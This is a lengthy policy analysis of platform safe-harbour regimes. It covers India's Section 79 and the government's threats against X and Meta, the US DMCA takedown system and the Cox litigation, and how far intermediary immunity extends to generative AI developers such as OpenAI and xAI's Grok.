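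All four cases are on hold. Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Seeks Centre's Reply on Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bombay court gave the government until the 29th to answer Kamra's challenge. The government instead asked the Supreme Court to take over the cases. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that the Supreme Court halted them on 22 July and set 10 August as the date for responses. The Bombay court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The Supreme Court seems not to have issued a decision by early December.

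The stay pauses the lawsuits but not the notices, so officials can keep using the portal while the challenges are on hold. The Gujarat High Court has meanwhile told X to join the portal. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that X asked the court on 14 August to change that direction.

### Meta and the prime minister's video

On 23 July 2026 Narendra Modi posted a video promising young people strict action against those who leak exam papers. Facebook later restricted it in India for five or six hours. *Meta ready to apologise for brief restriction of PM Modi’s Facebook post* (Singh, 2026) reports that users saw a message saying the video was unavailable because of a legal request. Meta blamed a technical error and told a parliamentary committee on 3 August that it was ready to apologise. MeitY called the explanation "inadequate".

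On 5 August the committee's secretariat wrote to MeitY. The Pioneer's *PM's video removed from FB* (2026) quotes the letter, which demanded an "unqualified apology" from Mark Zuckerberg within three days. Otherwise, it said, Meta's immunity "may be withdrawn" and the authorities could act against him as a publisher. The chairman, Nishikant Dubey of the ruling party, told reporters there would be "a flood of FIRs across the country". An FIR, or first information report, opens a police investigation.

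The committee could not carry out this threat, since parliamentary committees only make recommendations. The legal basis was also weak. The letter cited Section 79(3), under which a platform loses protection if it takes part in an unlawful act or leaves unlawful material up after learning of it. Facebook had instead taken down a lawful video. The committee had a stronger legal basis when it demanded action under the same subsection against platforms that fail to remove child sexual abuse material.

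Dubey asked what ordinary people could expect if Meta treated the prime minister's post this way. The question was fair, since Meta restricted more than five million items in India in the first half of 2026. If the message about a legal request was accurate, the system that removes posts at officials' request had acted on a post by the head of the government. This is only a possibility, because press accounts of Meta's later meeting with ministry officials do not give the details of its explanation. But a platform that fears losing its immunity for acting too slowly on notices has reason to automate its response, and automation makes such mistakes more likely.

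Meta's executives met ministry officials the same day. Open Magazine's *Meta Under Fire* reports that Zuckerberg had apologised for child abuse material, deepfakes and errors in running the platform. An unnamed source said officials had told Meta that, because "they select who receives the content", it was not an intermediary, which would mean Meta already had no immunity.

The warnings continued after the apology. On 18 August, Patrika's *Meta को सरकार की दो टूक* (2026) reported that the ministry had told Meta it would lose its safe harbour if it broke Indian law. A month later, Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported that the government was questioning whether Meta's advertising was compatible with its status as an intermediary. Advertising may give the government its strongest case, because Meta reviews ads before they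 run and takes money to show them to chosen audiences, which makes its role harder to describe as passive.

### Binding advisories

MeitY often sends platforms advisories, which are letters explaining how it expects them to apply the law. A proposed Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to comply with any advisory, clarification, direction or guideline that the ministry issues in writing. Ignoring one would then be a failure of due diligence, and under Rule 7 the platform could lose its immunity.

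Accounts conflict on whether this rule is in force. *Tightening the Safe Harbour* (Sundaram, 2026), a law firm's article from April, describes it as part of a second set of amendments that the ministry had already made. But on 22 August, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cited an official who said the ministry might notify the "proposed rule" separately from the rest. The newspaper's account is more convincing, at least up to that date, because a rule cannot bind anyone while officials are still considering whether to notify it. Its coverage of later advisories fits this reading, since it describes the ministry as urging platforms to act in October and calling on them to act in December, which suggests requests rather than orders. The wording of headlines is weak evidence, though.

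These two advisories illustrate what the rule could do. Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reports that the October advisory, issued during protests, asked for fast action on misleading content, along with labels, context and campaigns to inform users. Much misleading content is lawful. If the advisory had been binding, a platform that left up a misleading but lawful post about a protest would have had to worry about losing its immunity for everything else.

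The December advisory would help people whose posts disappear without explanation. On 2 December, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that MeitY had asked platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A, and platforms could apparently still ignore it.

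Sundaram notes that each advisory under the proposal would have to state its legal basis and stay consistent with the Act. A platform could therefore ask a court to reject an advisory that went too far, but it would have to risk its immunity to find out whether the court agreed. At present MeitY must amend the rules and publish the change in the gazette to add a condition. Under the proposal it could add one by letter, so it could change the conditions whenever its concerns changed.

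### The proposal to end blanket protection

In November 2026 officials said the government was considering a larger change, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). It would end general immunity for social media services that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress posts. Only services that carry messages between users without interfering would keep it. A senior official argued that a service that uses algorithms in this way is no longer "just a pipeline". Another asked who should be responsible if a platform's software shows explicit material to a child.

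The discussions were at an early stage on 4 November, and the ministry did not reply to the newspaper's questions. The officials said the change would require an amendment to the Act and a consultation. That is hard to reconcile with what Meta reportedly heard in August, because Parliament would not need to amend the Act if ranking posts already disqualified a platform. The old wording about selecting the receiver supports the August position. Business Standard's *Why India may rethink social media safe harbour over algorithmic influence* (2026) sets out the platforms' counterargument that users create the posts and platforms provide the infrastructure for sharing them.

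The officials have identified a weakness in the 2008 law, since a platform that recommends a violent video to a million people has done more than pass it along. It is less certain that ending the immunity would make users safer, because a claimant would still need a law that makes the platform responsible. If such a law exists, the platform would have a stronger reason to remove any doubtful content.

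Platforms appoint officers, publish reports and answer notices to keep their immunity. If Parliament took immunity away from every service that ranks posts, it would also need another penalty to enforce those duties.

The same officials suggested letting people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. One said that most such removals require a police complaint or a court order. But the rules already let the person shown complain directly to the platform, which since February has had two hours to act. If officials believe that victims have no direct route, the existing one may be little known or may work badly, and a new right would not fix either problem.

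### The case for threats and the case against

The government's best argument is that the old 36-hour limit was too slow once a post had gone viral, a view Singh (2026) reports from officials in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. This is surely right for an intimate video or a convincing deepfake. Officials also argue that large foreign companies ignore Indian law until someone threatens them. Twitter's ten weeks without the required officers support this, as do the tests in which platforms left up nearly all the hate speech that researchers reported. The ministry would probably have got less compliance if it could only make requests.

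Critics reply that a condition written for safety becomes political leverage. Gupta uses the term "jawboning" for officials informally pressuring a company to do what they might not be able to order lawfully. He adds that the executive both makes the complaint and judges whether it is justified. The dispute over Modi's video is a clear example of leverage, since the committee threatened Meta's immunity over something that Section 79 does not penalise. Dubey also complained about Zuckerberg's remarks on the 2024 election, which had nothing to do with any condition of immunity.

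This evidence does not show that every threat was a pretext. The 2026 warnings repeatedly mentioned child sexual abuse material, and any government would press platforms about that. But the same penalty covers hosting abuse material, leaving a staff position unfilled and offending the prime minister's party, so a company can't easily tell which of them would actually make it lose its immunity.

### A penalty too large to use

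| Date | Who made the threat | Complaint | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The government, in court | Twitter's missing officers and address | Twitter hired three officers |
| By July 2022 | MeitY | Blocking orders to Twitter | Twitter sued, lost and received a fine |
| 5 August 2026 | Parliamentary committee | Removal of Modi's video | Zuckerberg reportedly apologised |
| 18 August 2026 | MeitY | Meta's handling of abuse material and deepfakes | Officials discussed changing the law in November |

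Officials threaten forfeiture more often than they impose it, partly because they cannot impose it alone. They need a lawsuit or prosecution over a particular post, and then a judge who agrees with them. A judge might well read Rule 7 narrowly if asked to expose a company to claims over all its users' posts because it had hired a contractor instead of an employee. The government would then lose the case and could no longer use the threat. Until a court rules, platforms have to take the broad reading seriously.

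Carrying out the threat would also hurt the government. A platform without immunity might remove far more political speech, including the ruling party's, or leave the country. Modi posted his own message to young people on Instagram and Facebook. Reuters noted in 2021 that the dispute with Twitter had raised concern about whether American companies could do business in India.

Even a threat that officials are unlikely to carry out can work if they ask for something cheap. Suppose losing its immunity would cost a platform 500 million dollars. If officials want an apology or a new officer, at a cost of 2 million, the platform should agree if it sees more than a 0.4% chance that they will carry out the threat. If they want better detection of abuse material, at a cost of 50 million, it should agree only if it sees more than a 10% chance. A platform that puts the chance at 2% would therefore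 hire the officer but not improve its detection.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the disputes with Twitter and Meta. Twitter hired three people and Zuckerberg reportedly apologised, but no report describes either company rebuilding its moderation in response. A smaller penalty, which Rule 7 does not provide, could achieve more if the government were willing to use it. A 90% chance of a 60 million dollar fine would cost the platform 54 million on average, enough to justify spending 50 million on detection.

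Another explanation for why forfeiture is rare is that threats succeed and make it unnecessary. Twitter's appointments fit this explanation, but the rest of the record fits it less well. Platforms that feared losing all immunity over poor moderation would be unlikely to have approved advertisements calling for violence during an election.

Once a court had imposed forfeiture, the government would also have less leverage over the platform. A platform that had lost immunity for all posts would still have a reason to remove unlawful ones, since it could be liable for each, but it would have much less reason to obey a notice about a post it believed to be lawful.

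## What did the DMCA's takedown conditions achieve?

American courts have held that a large company lost its immunity, which no Indian court appears to have done. Cox Communications, an internet provider, had a policy of disconnecting repeat copyright infringers but rarely enforced it. After Cox lost its immunity, a jury ordered it to pay record companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out that verdict because Cox was not liable even without immunity. The DMCA's conditions have led platforms to remove billions of links to pirated work, along with some lawful material. But the conditions rely on the threat of liability, which the Court has now largely removed for internet providers.

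### How Section 512 works

Section 512 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code sets the conditions for four activities: carrying data across a network, keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery, hosting material for users, and linking to it, as a search engine does. A company that qualifies owes no damages for its users' infringement, though a court can still issue some limited orders against it.

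To qualify for any of the four safe harbors, a company must adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell its users about it and "reasonably implement" it. Congress did not specify how many complaints make someone a repeat infringer. An internet provider that only carries data has to do little else to qualify.

A host must meet more conditions. It must register an agent to receive complaints, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must remove material "expeditiously" once it knows that the material is infringing, learns of facts that make the infringement obvious, or receives a valid notice. Congress set no deadline in hours. Search engines must respond to notices in much the same way.

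A valid notice contains six things:

1. The signature of the copyright owner or an agent.
2. The name of the copyrighted work.
3. The infringing material, with enough detail to find it.
4. The sender's contact details.
5. A statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised.
6. A statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

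The threat of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to have authority to complain. A record company that wrongly calls a video infringing has not committed perjury if it owns the song.

After removing material, a host must promptly tell the user, who can send a counter-notice. The user must declare under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues the user first. A host that skips these steps keeps its immunity from the copyright owner's claims. It loses only a separate protection against claims by the user, and most platforms' terms of service leave users with few claims to bring.

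Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing, or that a platform removed it by mistake, must pay for the resulting damage, including legal fees. Congress also specified that platforms need not monitor their services or look for infringement to qualify for immunity, so they can wait for complaints.

### One notice, from complaint to restoration

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video on YouTube of her young children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. Universal Music, which administered the song's copyright, listed the video in a takedown notice on 4 June. By the next day YouTube had removed it and emailed Lenz. She sent a counter-notice on 7 June, but Universal objected that she had left out the required statement under penalty of perjury, and YouTube did not restore the video. She sent another with a lawyer's help on 27 June, and YouTube put the video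 back in mid-July, about six weeks after removing it.

Lenz sued Universal for misrepresentation, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* that a copyright owner must consider fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, before sending a notice. The court added that an honest belief that the copying isn't fair use is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. The two sides settled in 2018, eleven years after the notice. Because the penalty requires proof of what the sender believed, it does little to deter careless notices.

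YouTube now screens counter-notices before it forwards them. For removals between July and December 2023, YouTube reports that users challenged 7.5% of those requested through its public web form. Across all its tools, it forwarded 21.4% of counter-notices and rejected 75.8% because they omitted something the law requires, such as an address, or did not explain why the user had the right to use the material. Fewer than 1% of counter-notices ended in a lawsuit. The procedure favours the minority of users who complete it correctly.

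### Why Indian copyright complaints follow separate rules

When India's Parliament widened the safe harbour in 2008, it also amended Section 81 of the Information Technology Act so that nothing in the Act restricts a person's rights under copyright law. Copyright owners therefore kept remedies that other complainants lacked. Parliament added a takedown procedure to the Copyright Act in 2012, and the Copyright Rules of 2013 supplied the details.

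| Step | United States, hosting platforms | India, copyright complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | 36 hours |
| Who must act to end the removal | The user, by sending a counter-notice | Nobody, if the complainant gets no court order |
| When the material can return | 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice, unless the complainant sues | After 21 days, unless the complainant produces a court order |

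In India, the complainant must undertake to sue the uploader and has to act to keep the material down, whereas in the United States the material stays down for good if the user ignores the takedown email. However, an Indian platform can choose whether to restore the material after 21 days.

In *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), the Delhi High Court held that platforms can also use the Section 79 safe harbour against copyright claims. But it did not extend *Shreya Singhal*'s court-order requirement to copyright. A specific notice from the owner is enough to give the platform knowledge, so a film studio can still get material removed quickly by private complaint, as anyone could under the 2011 Rules.

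### How many notices are wrong

The most thorough evidence on American notices comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), which reports three studies. The first consisted of surveys and interviews with more than three dozen platforms and copyright owners. The second used a random sample of about 1,800 of the 108 million removal requests in a public archive for six months of 2013, nearly all of which were sent to Google Search. The third covered requests to Google's image search, which more often came from individuals and small businesses.

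In the second study, 4.2% of requests targeted material that plainly did not match the work the sender named. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests had this error. The researchers found reasons to doubt the validity of 28.4% of requests, such as a vague description of the material or a plausible case for fair use. They questioned about 70% of the image-search requests. One prolific complainant sent many of these, but more than a third of the requests from other senders also looked doubtful.

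These rates measure how many notices were questionable, but a questionable notice can still identify a pirated film. The researchers also could not check every licence or see pages that had since disappeared. The 4.2% is the most reliable figure because it requires only comparing the work named with the material targeted, without any legal judgment. It can't be compared with Dara's results, because he tested how companies handled bad notices, not how many notices were bad.

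The interviews help explain why platforms let mistakes through. Companies described removing material when they were unsure, because wrongly keeping it could be very expensive. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, even if the owner lost less. The companies also said that users rarely sent counter-notices. Urban and colleagues concluded that bulk senders' automated systems left little room for human review, and found mistakes by both software and people.

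The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, finished its own review in May 2020 and called the system "unbalanced" (*Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512*). Platforms told the Office that Section 512 had let them grow without ruinous lawsuits, while copyright owners complained that material reappeared as soon as they had it removed. The Office recommended no wholesale changes but suggested that Congress adjust details such as the rules on repeat infringers and on what counts as knowledge of infringement.

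Part of the Copyright Office's reasoning is weak. As quoted in Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System*, the Office treated copyright owners' nearly uniform dissatisfaction as a sign that the law was missing some of its objectives. Owners would want more protection under almost any balance, so their complaints are weak evidence that the current one is wrong. Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders* (2020) objects that the Office weighed platforms against copyright owners and left out the public. The objection has some force, since people whose lawful posts are removed belong to neither group.

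### Five billion links

Notices have multiplied since those studies. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that copyright owners asked Google Search to remove more than five billion web addresses in 2025, about 14 million a day. Google removed 54%. Another 35% were not in its index, so it put them on a list to keep them out of future results. About 8% repeated earlier requests, and Google took no action on about 3%. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of the addresses.

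The 2013 error rate can't be applied to these requests, because the mix of senders is different. Link-Busters mainly targets a small set of pirate libraries, and TorrentFreak considers it accurate. Other senders have reported Wikipedia entries, dictionaries and government websites. Google usually catches such errors when the site is well known, so small sites are at greater risk. Those sites also have less protection than YouTube's users, because the counter-notice procedure in Section 512 covers material that a host stores for its users but not search results.

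Microsoft's search engine, Bing, refuses even fewer requests. Microsoft reports that it accepted removal requests for 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses that copyright owners submitted between January and June 2026. That figure excludes notices that didn't meet the legal requirements. YouTube, which counts such notices, removed 86.3% of the videos reported through its web form in late 2023. It rejected about 6% as probable false claims of ownership and another 6% as invalid.

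The totals show that the takedown condition gets links removed quickly and in very large numbers, but they do not show that piracy fell. A pirate site can move to a new address for very little money, and each move adds to the number of requests.

### Content ID

YouTube handles most copyright complaints outside Section 512. Its Content ID system compares each upload with a library of recordings and films that copyright owners supply. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or gives the owner its advertising income, depending on what the owner chose in advance. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that Content ID claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site that year. Owners chose to take the advertising income in more than 90% of these claims.

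Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. The claimant, not YouTube, decides the dispute first, and the uploader wins if the claimant withdraws the claim or does not respond within 30 days. Some of the 8.7 million successful disputes may therefore have succeeded only because the claimant did not reply. If the claimant rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and those who did so in 2025 won 75% of the time. After a failed appeal, the dispute can move into the ordinary DMCA procedure. Only 10,698 claims reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

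A dispute rate of half a percent could mean that the system is very accurate or that users give up. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In late 2023, uploaders abandoned 94% of the disputes that claimants had rejected, although more than half of the appeals they pursued succeeded. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the abandoned disputes would not all have succeeded.

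Errors also spread further than with single notices. YouTube describes a news channel that added public-domain footage of a NASA Mars rover to the library. The software then generated claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the system for *Out of Tune?* by uploading several thousand private videos, and judged its matching technology advanced. But software can match a recording perfectly and still enforce a right that the claimant does not own, as in the NASA case.

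### Why some platforms exceeded the conditions

Urban and colleagues sorted platforms into three groups. Some received few notices and had people read them. Others received so many that they processed them automatically. A third group had added filters or let large copyright owners remove material directly. This last group went beyond Section 512, which does not require such technology, as Karaganis and Urban (2015) point out in *The rise of the robo notice*.

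YouTube's history suggests that private deals and the risk of lawsuits mattered more than the immunity. As part of a licensing deal with Warner Music in September 2006, YouTube promised to build a system for identifying copyrighted material. It launched that system, Content ID, in 2007, after the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion in March. Viacom's lawsuit came too late to have prompted the promise, but other record companies were already threatening to sue while YouTube negotiated, and a licence was partly a way to avoid those lawsuits.

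The immunity was also less certain than the statute's wording suggests. Viacom argued that YouTube knew about the infringement and profited from material it could control, either of which could have ended its protection. The case lasted seven years before the companies settled. Firms with immunity generally do only what the law requires to keep it, but a platform that is unsure whether a judge will find it compliant has reason to do more.

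Advertising then gave both sides a reason to keep the system. YouTube had paid copyright owners more than $12 billion through Content ID by December 2024, and it keeps a share of the income from videos that it would otherwise have had to remove. This shift from blocking videos to making money from them, which Grosse Ruse-Khan considers in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, probably explains the growth of Content ID better than any legal duty does. The immunity let YouTube survive and negotiate from a stronger position, since owners could not easily win damages over material it removed on request.

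### Cox and the policy on paper

The record company BMG sued Cox in 2014 over subscribers who shared its songs. Cox had a thirteen-step policy. As complaints about a subscriber accumulated, it sent warnings, then temporarily suspended the account, and after the thirteenth complaint it would consider termination.

In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit described how Cox's staff applied this policy. Until the autumn of 2012, Cox reconnected the subscribers it had terminated. A manager told colleagues that terminating a subscriber once met the DMCA's requirement, so the count could start again. When Cox stopped reconnecting people, terminations fell from an average of about 15 accounts a month to fewer than one. Cox also deleted notices from BMG's agent without reading them, after objecting to the settlement demands in them.

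The judges held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and therefore had no immunity. They examined Cox's emails and the number of terminations as well as the written policy. Judges in Edelman's employment cases often looked only at the written policy. One difference is that the DMCA required Cox to "implement" its policy, so the judges had to consider what Cox did. Another is that BMG had millions of dollars at stake and could use the lawsuit to obtain Cox's internal messages. The process was slow, with the ruling coming more than five years after Cox changed its practice on reconnections.

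BMG still had to prove that Cox was liable. According to a University of Akron law-school post on the trial, the jury had only circumstantial evidence that subscribers had infringed and that Cox knew enough to be responsible. The appeals court threw out the $25 million verdict because the jury had received the wrong instructions about what Cox had to know to be liable, and the companies settled.

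Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018 over the same period. Cox had received 163,148 notices and terminated 32 subscribers, according to Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*. One subscriber can attract many notices, so these figures do not give a termination rate. The jury awarded $1 billion for about 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 per work.

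According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the appeals court rejected one of the two grounds for that verdict, vicarious liability, because Cox charged a flat fee and so did not profit directly from infringement. It upheld the other, contributory infringement, because Cox had kept serving people it knew would infringe. It also ordered a new trial on damages.

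On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the second ground as well. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can show this by proving either that the company encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026), a law professor, notes that the majority seemingly rejected the older test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

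### What happens to a shield when the liability shrinks

Sony had argued that the safe harbours would have no effect if internet providers were not obliged to terminate repeat infringers. The Court replied that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Congress had offered protection from a liability that it never wrote into the statute. Judges had developed that liability case by case, so the Court could narrow it without changing Section 512.

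Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to the reasoning. She argued that providers no longer face "any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to comply with the DMCA. The simple model of a firm's choice leads to the same conclusion, because disconnecting a customer costs a provider the monthly fee and now avoids almost no expected damages. Nixon Peabody (2026) likewise told clients that the ruling could weaken providers' incentive to enforce their policies.

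Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, correctly replies that the Court did not tell providers to ignore infringement. Some providers may keep their policies out of habit, for commercial reasons or in case Congress acts. But Bercu's reply doesn't answer Sotomayor's point, which was about what providers have to lose.

Hosts have more to lose than internet providers. A platform that sells advertising beside pirated videos could still be vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement it can control. Some platforms also have licences to protect. Bing's high acceptance rate covers about three months after the ruling, which suggests that at least one search engine did not stop processing notices. This is weak evidence, because a search engine loses far less by removing a link than an internet provider does by losing a subscriber. The Congressional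 Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue platforms, online marketplaces and AI companies over their users' infringement.

Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told senators on 12 May 2026 that the decision had left "a bit of a hole in the law" (Donaldson, 2026, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*). She suggested that Congress could define contributory infringement itself. In her written evidence, she also asked for courts to have the power to order internet providers to block foreign websites devoted mainly to piracy, without deciding whether the providers had done anything wrong (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026). A provider would have to obey such an order even if its risk of damages were small. *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* (Law360) reports that members of both chambers have introduced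 bills along these lines.

### Rights holders, users and small platforms

Large copyright owners gained the most. They can remove millions of links without a lawsuit and earn money from copies on YouTube. Smaller owners have the same right to send notices but have to keep finding the copies themselves. In 2025, 4,454 owners used Content ID, while 295,531 sent requests through the web form. YouTube limits access to Content ID because one false entry in its library can affect thousands of videos. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves most owners with the weaker web form.

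Congress gave small copyright owners another option, the Copyright Claims Board, which hears minor disputes. The board has received more than 2,000 claims, and most people appear before it without a lawyer. The Copyright Office considers it a success. However, about 30% of respondents use their right to opt out, and the owner must then go to federal court or give up.

Users gained platforms where they can post without permission. This may be the law's largest benefit to them, though nobody can measure it. The safeguards against wrongful removal have helped them less. Few people send counter-notices, YouTube rejects most of those it receives, and false accusers rarely pay damages. Users can bring misrepresentation claims to the Copyright Claims Board, which is cheaper than a federal lawsuit like Lenz's, but they must still prove that the sender knew the claim was false. The Cox ruling helps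 users by giving internet providers less reason to cut off a whole household when one member is accused of infringement.

A small platform can afford to meet the basic conditions, which are to register an agent, read the notices and close the accounts of repeat infringers. Karaganis and Urban quote an entrepreneur who said that notice and takedown was "written into the DNA" of the internet sector. But Section 512 is a defence that a company has to prove in court, and proving it can cost more than a new company has. Universal Music sued Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube, even though Veoh removed material on request and ran a filter. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009, went bankrupt in 2010, and won again on appeal in 2011.

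Filters add to YouTube's advantage over small platforms. YouTube has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools, and the digital rights group EFF argues that no competitor could afford to match them if the law required it. Congress has not required filters, but record companies may demand them from a small platform that wants licences. The Cox ruling gives small platforms some relief, since an innocent service can now defeat a contributory infringement claim without proving that it met every safe harbour condition.

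## How far does the comparison between platforms and AI developers hold?

India's Section 79 and America's Section 512 protect companies that handle other people's content. An AI developer's product usually creates new content, and sometimes acts without any user, so these protections probably cover little of what developers do. The comparison with platforms is strongest when a customer deliberately misuses a model and weakest when a model causes harm that nobody asked for.

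### Whether Section 79 covers AI output

In July 2026 a member of India's lower house asked the government whether chatbots and other generative AI services count as intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, replied on 29 July that this "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The member also asked whether the government would issue separate guidelines for systems that generate content and those that only help people reach it. Prasada did not promise any, so courts will have to apply wording that Parliament wrote in 2008.

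Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local doctor, and the answer includes an invented criminal conviction. The user started the exchange and received the answer, so the developer can argue that it did not start the transmission or choose the receiver. But the developer's software selected every word, which counts against the developer under the rule on selecting or modifying content. The false claim is probably not third-party information either, because no third party supplied it. The developer would have a better case if the user had pasted in a defamatory letter and asked for a translation.

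A German court reasoned similarly about the AI summaries above Google's search results. Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims that tied two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, partly because they contained connections not found in any of the linked sources.

The developer of an image generator has an even weaker claim to immunity when the tool edits a photo, because it modifies what the user supplied. The developer could reply that the user decided what the picture would show. The Information Technology Act partly supports this reply, since it defines an "originator" to include anyone who causes a message to be generated. But the definition also includes anyone who generates a message, so it could cover the developer as well as the user.

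The Calcutta High Court touched on this comparison in *IndiaMART v. OpenAI*, in which an online marketplace complained that ChatGPT left its links out of answers. The court refused an interim order and sent the dispute to a final hearing. Mohapatra reports in *Generative AI* that the court considered language models closer to originators than to passive intermediaries. But the same article describes the user as the originator and ChatGPT as the intermediary, so the ruling is a poor guide to how a court would finally decide.

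For open models, which anyone can download and run, the comparison depends on who made the model and who runs it. A website that stores a model file for someone else resembles a video host because the file is third-party information and the site does not alter it. The site would have a good claim to immunity for the file if it met the other conditions. If the site also runs the model for visitors, it produces the output and is in much the same position as a chatbot company. A developer that publishes its own model cannot call the file third-party information.

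These distinctions affect whether India can enforce its February 2026 rules on synthetic content by threatening to remove immunity. If a court decides that an image generator never had immunity, the company has none to lose, and only other laws, such as those on obscenity, can give it a reason to comply. Singh (2026), in *Govt vs Meta*, reports that officials argue Meta acts as a publisher. That argument would make courts more likely to deny immunity to AI developers, because if ranking posts disqualifies Meta, a chatbot that writes the text itself should also be disqualified.

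In the United States, Section 230 also protects a service only for information that someone else provided. On 24 March 2026 a federal judge in California decided two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that the judge refused Meta protection in *Bouck* because its AI tools had allegedly generated some of the false statements, but granted it in *Suddeth* because Meta's software had only spread what the scammers wrote. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when the judge held that federal securities law barred their claims. Chatbot cases have mostly been about product design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a court let claims over a minor's conversations go ahead because the company plausibly owed a duty of care.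 Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 protection in a case over its chatbot. Even companies with a good Section 230 argument now have less certainty, because on 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects the defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects longer and costlier lawsuits as a result.

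### Permission for under-tested models

In 2024 MeitY tried to control the release of AI models without settling whether their developers were intermediaries. That February, Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister, said the answer breached the IT Rules. On 1 March the ministry sent intermediaries an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any under-tested or unreliable AI model, to label the model's possible errors, and to report back within 15 days.

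Three days later Chandrasekhar said that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission. He also described the process as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue, although the advisory included no promise of protection from lawsuits. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement.

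The first version was hard to defend because MeitY did not define adequate testing, name anyone to examine models or set itself a deadline for deciding. A refused company would therefore not have known what to fix. But the replacement requires very little, since a company can warn users that its model makes mistakes without making the model more reliable. Officials have since considered a milder advance control for social media. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* reports that officials discussing an end to safe harbour were also examining advance notice of major product changes.

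### Grok made the images and X published them

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could tag Grok, an AI chatbot, and ask it to undress people in photos on the site. Grok's developer, xAI, had owned X since earlier that year, so one corporate group both generated the images and hosted them. According to Fortune (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December. That figure, which also appears in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*, works out to about 190 images a minute.

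On 29 December, MeitY sent all intermediaries an advisory telling them to review how they moderated content, according to JurisHour. On 2 January 2026 it wrote to X directly, giving the company 72 hours to report what it had done and threatening to withdraw its safe harbour, according to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026). Some of the demands were ordinary platform regulation. X had to remove the unlawful images, suspend the accounts responsible, and show that its compliance officer was supervising the work. But MeitY also ordered a technical review of Grok itself, including how it processed prompts and handled images.

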